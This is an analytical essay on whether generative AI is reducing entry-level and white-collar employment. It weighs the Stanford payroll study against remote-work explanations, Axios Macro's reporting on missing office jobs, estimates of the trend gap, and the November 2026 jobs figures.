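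None of this contradicts the Stanford study. Suppose an exposed occupation employs 1,000 people, 80 of them under 26. If employment of these younger workers falls by 11%, nine jobs disappear, less than 1% of the total. If employers hire nine experienced people instead, neither total employment nor the occupational mix changes. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Employment in the sample's most exposed group has grown by about 4% since November 2022, compared with 6% overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the absence of widespread job losses as their first finding.

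The Yale researchers acknowledged that their method could miss small effects, much as someone sure to notice a burning house might overlook a small fire on the stove. They also wrote that their results were consistent with evidence of AI harming early-career workers, which Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) did not mention. The article went beyond the study by attributing weak hiring mainly to economic conditions and government actions. Its figures for those causes came from Challenger's count of announced layoffs, which gives little information about graduates who were never hired.

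### The remote-work papers

Axios Macro's lead item on June 2, 2026, *Career ladder's disappearing rung*, covered two papers that give the difficulty of training beginners remotely as the cause. This explanation fits the age pattern better than interest rates do.

In their New York Fed paper, Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais compared jobs that people can do from home, such as software development, with jobs they must do in person, such as nursing. Between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, unemployment among young graduates in the first kind of job rose by about one percentage point, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while it fell slightly for older graduates in the same fields. In the in-person jobs, little gap opened between young and old.

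Their estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among graduates under 29 would amount to about 0.4 percentage points, since the rate rose only from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% since 2022. The comparison also stops in 2024, the year the decline in the Stanford study first becomes statistically significant with firm controls. Remote work could explain most of the earlier rise, and AI could explain much of what followed.

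Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) is a more direct challenge because its data run through 2025. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. High AI exposure and high suitability for remote work each predicted, on its own, a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated the two effects together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often until it was indistinguishable from zero.

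The calculation depends on occupations that score high on either remote work or AI exposure and low on the other, because most score similarly on both. Financial analysts can work from home and use AI for much of their work, while carpenters can do neither, so comparing the two can't show which factor matters. Bank tellers and receptionists are more useful to compare because AI can do many of their tasks but they have to work in person. If junior hiring holds steady in those jobs, remote work is the likelier cause of declines in other occupations.

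Remote work explains little of the gap in the ADP data. Young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed jobs even where remote work was impractical. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap between the most and least exposed groups narrowed only from 18 points to 15. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an AI effect, so they suspect the disagreement comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used hiring records from online résumés and defined junior workers partly by position, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and age. Payrolls are a better record of who has a job, but ADP's sample covers only one country and leans toward large firms.

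Lambert and Schindler also disagree with the Google economists, who found that job ads for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel. Lambert and Schindler's data showed employers in these occupations increasingly asking for more than three years' experience. If interest rates had simply reduced all hiring, employers would have had no obvious reason to ask for more experience.

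Axios presented remote work as "a different culprit", though it also quoted the New York Fed economists' view that AI might matter more in the future. It did not mention Lambert and Schindler's caution that their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and don't rule out strong effects of AI on jobs.

### Graduates in summer 2026

Fairlie and Wu studied the graduates whom AI should have affected most, those looking for work in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared 2026 with the four previous summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, two groups that don't have quite the same combination of inexperience and work exposed to AI. Unemployment among recent graduates did not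 spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to either group. They found some evidence that it was higher where remote work was more available.

The result is evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but not necessarily against a slower decline. It comes from the small federal survey, in which a moderate change can be hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Unemployment figures also leave out graduates who give up on software and settle for other work, a shift that would show up in the Stanford data.

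The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compares graduates by the AI exposure of their college majors. It reports that initial employment fell by five percentage points among the most exposed graduates and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

### Which studies Irwin covered

It is unclear whether Irwin wrote the Axios articles on the Stanford, Google and Yale studies. The remote-work item ran in the newsletter he leads, but either he or Courtenay Brown could have written it.

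Irwin and Brown's November 2026 article about missing white-collar jobs covers none of these studies. It reports on research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The main estimate in that research compares white-collar employment with its pre-pandemic trend and does not separate workers by age.

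## Employment totals by industry

The Burning Glass estimate is part of Axios Macro's coverage of industry-wide job totals, which began in September 2025. These totals are less detailed than the payroll records in the Stanford study, but they come out every month, and economists can compare them with output to see whether an industry is shrinking or maintaining output with fewer workers. Irwin, Courtenay Brown or both may have written the unattributed items discussed here.

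### Investment without hiring

Axios' *Booming investment, slumping jobs* (September 2025) reported that companies were spending heavily on AI but barely hiring. Employers added 27,000 jobs a month between May and August, compared with 168,000 a month in 2024. Information-processing equipment and software contributed more to economic growth in the first half of 2025 than consumer spending did. In a survey of chief executives of big companies, 38% planned to cut staff within six months, while 89% expected to maintain or increase capital spending.

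The explanation came from Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, who pointed out that data centers take many people to build but few to run. A data center adds to GDP while companies are building and equipping it, and again each year through the computing services it sells. The construction crews leave after the first stage, and the second needs few staff. (Imported chips don't add to GDP directly, because statisticians subtract imports, so the comparison with consumer spending somewhat flatters AI's contribution.)

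Kashkari (2025), in *Three Questions*, also described how AI could reduce construction employment without replacing builders. If data centers offer high returns, investors demand higher returns from other borrowers, which raises long-term interest rates and makes projects such as apartment buildings less attractive. This was one of three explanations he considered for why financial markets were strong while hiring was weak. He also cited an estimate that lower immigration accounted for a third to a half of the fall in job creation. Weeks later, Kitco's *Fed's Kashkari says he's skeptical AI is replacing workers* (2025) reported his doubts about direct replacement.

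Powell, then Fed chair, was similarly careful. He told Axios that companies that used to hire straight from college might now be able to use AI more, but added that "job creation more broadly has slowed down. The economy has slowed down." A slowdown is compatible with the strong investment figures. If most of the economy outside AI was barely growing, most employers had little reason to hire, regardless of what AI could do.

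### Output and jobs in office industries

Five months later, on February 12, the newsletter's lead item gave more specific evidence. According to Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), the item covered the core white-collar sectors, economist Gad Levanon's term for finance, information, and professional and business services. These sectors produce more than 40% of US GDP with about 20% of the country's workers. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* reported that employment in these sectors had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022, even though their output had kept growing, while private employment elsewhere had risen by 4.1%.

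In *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, Levanon had divided these sectors' output by their number of employees. If a consulting firm produces 6% more with 2% fewer people, for example, its output per employee rises by about 8%. He found that output per employee had grown faster after 2022 in the core white-collar sectors but not in the rest of the private sector. This is decent evidence that weak demand isn't the whole explanation, since firms short of customers would normally produce less as well.

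Rising output per employee is much weaker evidence about AI, because it also occurs when people work longer hours or when a company moves its back office abroad. Levanon acknowledged that his measure ignored hours and that the output and employment data define industries slightly differently. He considered AI a plausible contributor, but said he could not isolate its role from the data.

Axios offered a three-step account of the decline:

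1. In 2023, companies realized they had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, and cut back.
2. In 2023 and 2024, they streamlined and automated work to cope with smaller staffs, and found they could keep trimming.
3. In 2025 and 2026, they either saw AI extending those savings or expected it to do so soon.

Only the third step needs generative AI, and even there it is enough for employers to expect that AI will raise productivity. In PYMNTS's *Minneapolis Fed CEO Neel Kashkari Says AI Infrastructure Investment Has Kept Economy*, Kashkari said that businesses were cautious about hiring people they might not need if AI made them more productive. The steps also overlap. For example, an insurer that standardized its claims process in 2024 will find it easier to hand that process to AI in 2026, and it would be hard to say which change eliminated the jobs.

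### How many jobs are missing?

Axios estimated that these sectors would employ 2.3 million more people if the pandemic had never happened and hiring had continued at its 2010–2019 pace. They gained an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019 and lost an average of 191,000 a year over the three years to early 2026. That difference of 760,000 a year adds up to 2.28 million over three years, which is consistent with the estimate.

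That calculation starts in late 2022, but a world without the pandemic would have diverged from ours in early 2020. The two starting points give the same answer only if employment in late 2022 was roughly on its pre-pandemic trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* found that it was, using the trend from 2015 to 2019.

This casts doubt on the first of the three steps, because if employment had only just caught up with its trend, these sectors as a whole had not obviously hired too many people. Levanon went further and wrote that banks, insurers, consultancies and law firms "didn't overhire". But the trend is based on how many people companies used to add, which may differ from how many they needed in 2022. A firm that expected the boom to last could have overhired without exceeding its old trend.

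The number of missing jobs depends heavily on which years count as normal:

| Source | Years used for the trend | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, February 2026 | 2010–2019 | 2.3 million |
| Levanon, data to February 2026 | 2015–2019 | About 3 million |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported by Irwin and Brown | 2005–2019 | 1.5 million |

The lowest estimate is based on a period that includes the Great Recession, while the other two use only years of recovery and expansion. Levanon thought even "a generous haircut" would leave 2 million jobs missing, but a later report from the Burning Glass Institute, where he is chief economist, put the number below 2 million. All three estimates depend on employers being able to keep finding workers at the old rate. The US labor force shrank by about a million in the year to November 2026, so there may have been nobody to fill some of the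 missing jobs.

### Two dates for the peak

In June 2026, Axios dated the peak in core white-collar employment to April 2023, five months later than the date in its February article. Neither article explains the difference. The definition may have changed, since the June article used the government's broader category of financial activities, which includes real estate, and put the sectors' share of employment at 22% instead of 20%.

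Revisions may also have changed the date of the peak. Korn Ferry's *More Evidence of a ‘White-Collar Recession’* reported that a single revision in 2024 had removed about 500,000 jobs from these three sectors. If employment was nearly flat around its peak, a much smaller revision could move the date by several months.

Either date is too early for AI to be a likely cause of the decline, because ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022. But employment in financial activities did not peak until May 2025 and has since fallen by 129,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Hiring in 2021 is a less plausible explanation for a decline that began so late.

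### What the totals leave out

The bureau's payroll survey classifies people by their employer's industry and does not break the totals down by occupation or age. Core white-collar employment therefore includes a bank's receptionist but not a hospital's software developer. Professional and business services, the largest of the three sectors, also includes temp agencies, cleaning companies and security firms, so the white-collar total falls if a warehouse stops using agency staff.

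Levanon wrote that many of the missing jobs were junior positions that had quietly disappeared from hiring plans. That fits what employers have said about pausing recruitment, but employment totals can't confirm it. An insurer's headcount falls by 20 whether it hires 20 fewer graduates or dismisses 20 managers, and whether the reason is AI, higher interest rates or a new office in India.

Fast Company's *AI was supposed to put white-collar professionals at risk* covered another study by Levanon, which looked at occupations rather than industries. It found that clerical jobs such as data entry and bookkeeping were shrinking quickly, even after he allowed for how each industry was doing, while management, engineering, science and law were growing. This is somewhat better news for graduates than the industry totals, because the growing occupations more often require a degree, but it does not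 show whether the people filling those jobs are young or mid-career.

### A small part of the labor market

Axios' *The white-collar jobs contradiction that isn't* (2026), the newsletter's lead item on June 9, argued that office work could be declining while the overall job market was healthy. The core white-collar sectors had 34 million of the country's 159 million jobs. Employment in those sectors had fallen 2% since April 2023, while employment in all other sectors had risen 3.7%.

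The 2% decline in the core sectors is a loss of about 700,000 jobs. The other sectors had 125 million jobs by June 2026, so their 3.7% growth added about 4.5 million, roughly six times the core sectors' loss. Total employment therefore rose by about 3.8 million, or 2.4%.

Axios noted that far more people work in hospitals, restaurants and schools than in technology or consulting. That offers little comfort to someone looking for a first office job. A marketing graduate can't take a nursing job without training, and if she takes a restaurant job, she is underemployed. The newsletter also pointed out that white-collar workers are overrepresented among the people who write and read economic news, so their troubles may get more attention than their numbers warrant.

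In November, Irwin and Brown reported a loss of 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023 and a gain of 4.4 million jobs elsewhere, almost the same totals as in June. At the pace reported in June, 19,000 jobs a month, the loss should have grown by roughly 100,000. The decline may have slowed, or the researchers may have used older data or a narrower definition.

### The comparison with manufacturing

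The June newsletter's second item looked back at manufacturing, where employment plunged in the 2001 recession, partly because of competition from China and offshoring. In 2006 the national unemployment rate averaged just 4.6%, but manufacturing had 3 million fewer jobs than in 2000, a fall of 18%. Most of those jobs never came back, and manufacturing had 12.6 million jobs in May 2026, compared with more than 17 million in 2000.

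Economists call the damage from Chinese imports the "China shock". Their research found that the losses were concentrated in certain industries and places, and that many of the people affected retired early, stayed out of work or took lower-paid jobs. Axios Macro had already used this example in September 2025 to warn that AI could make Americans richer on average but greatly harm some of them.

The comparison supports the newsletter's main point, that good national figures can hide permanent job losses in one sector. But manufacturing lost about 3% of its jobs a year between 2000 and 2006, while the core white-collar sectors have so far lost less than 1% a year. The people affected also differ. A 50-year-old machinist whose plant closed often owned a house in a town with no other large employer. Graduates who were never hired are freer to move or retrain, though a bad start may hold back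 their pay for years.

Farming may be a closer match. Its share of US employment fell steadily by 20% per decade between 1880 and 1970 (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024). The core white-collar share fell from about 22.4% to 21.4% in just over three years in the June figures, which is roughly 13% per decade. That is a slow decline by historical standards, but three years is a short period to extrapolate from, and AI is improving much faster than tractors did.

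Politicians already disagreed about how much help displaced workers would need. In Axios' *The AI boom is great for stocks, not so much for jobs*, the White House adviser Jacob Helberg said that people who favored government involvement underestimated workers' resourcefulness, while Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wanted lawmakers to focus on retraining. Irwin and Brown later reported that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, had proposed spending revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

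### The recession warning and the November figures

Axios added a warning to its June argument that the next recession could bring a "bloodbath", since white-collar employment was falling even while GDP grew strongly. Companies that have learned to produce more with fewer people could respond to falling sales by cutting many jobs, and might not rehire afterward. Manufacturing followed that pattern after 2001. But employers that have already spent three years trimming staff may have fewer people they can do without.

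AI could also contribute to a recession by disappointing investors. According to Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, the AI boom supports the economy because companies spend heavily on data centers and equipment, and people whose shares have risen spend more. If investors lost faith in AI, both kinds of spending would weaken, and graduates could lose job opportunities because the technology had done less than expected.

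It is unclear from the latest figures whether a downturn is near. Employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The government also cut its estimate for September from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000. A month earlier, *דוח התעסוקה הפתיע* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site Walla, had cited 70,000 new jobs in professional and business services in October as evidence against predictions of an AI jobs collapse. That gain equals a tenth of the loss since 2023, but it was a first estimate, and the sector's employment hardly changed in November.

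Unemployment fell to 4%, its lowest since January 2025, because the labor force shrank. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 910,000 fewer unemployed people than a year earlier, but also about 120,000 fewer people in work. Brown noted that with fewer immigrants arriving, the economy may need far fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong" for much the same reason.

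Unemployment among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree fell from 2.9% to 2.4% over the year. That is hard to reconcile with a general white-collar slump, but the figure excludes graduates aged 22 to 24, many of whom are looking for their first job. Manufacturing has added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, helped by AI investment. These are among the clearest job gains from the AI boom, but few are likely to be entry-level office jobs.
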